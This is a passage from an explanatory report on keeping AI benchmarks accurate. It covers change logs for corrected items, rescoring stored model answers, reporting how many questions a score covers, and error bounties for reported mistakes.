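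A change log should record what changed in each item and why. In their collection of revisions, Xiao and Cai do this separately for questions, keys and graders, and distinguish well-supported corrections from those that depend on an unsettled assumption. Corrections can also be wrong. When Vendrow and colleagues compared 100 of their mathematics items with MMLU-Redux, the two sources disagreed on one, where an MMLU-Redux annotator had replaced a correct key with a wrong one. A log lets maintainers undo such a mistake without losing the other corrections.

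If evaluators store the models' full answers, they can mark them again under each new version of the benchmark at almost no cost. Publishing the old and new scores side by side then separates the effect of the correction from any improvement in the models. Evaluators also need to report how many questions each score covers. For example, the official scoring program for ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents, leaves out any question the model has no answer for. Gemma 4 31B had no valid answer for 53 of 285 questions and scored 58.0%, almost level with Haiku 5.5, which answered all of them. Gemma's score fell to 47.2% when the missing answers were counted as wrong.

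Benchmarks also need further correction after the first revision. Tu and colleagues cite SWE-bench Verified, where flawed tasks survived a large human review. *BioEVAL*'s organisers plan to return 19 of their withheld questions in a later release, once experts have revised them.

Organisers can keep finding errors by offering an *error bounty*, a payment for each confirmed error that an outsider reports. FrontierMath's organisers planned such rewards in 2024. A bounty attracts people with the right expertise, and paying only for confirmed errors discourages careless reports. But it is likely to repeat the bias of rechecking only failures, because model developers have the most reason to look for errors and gain nothing by reporting a wrong reference answer that their own model matched. Organisers could offset this by paying more for errors in items where most models' answers are marked correct.
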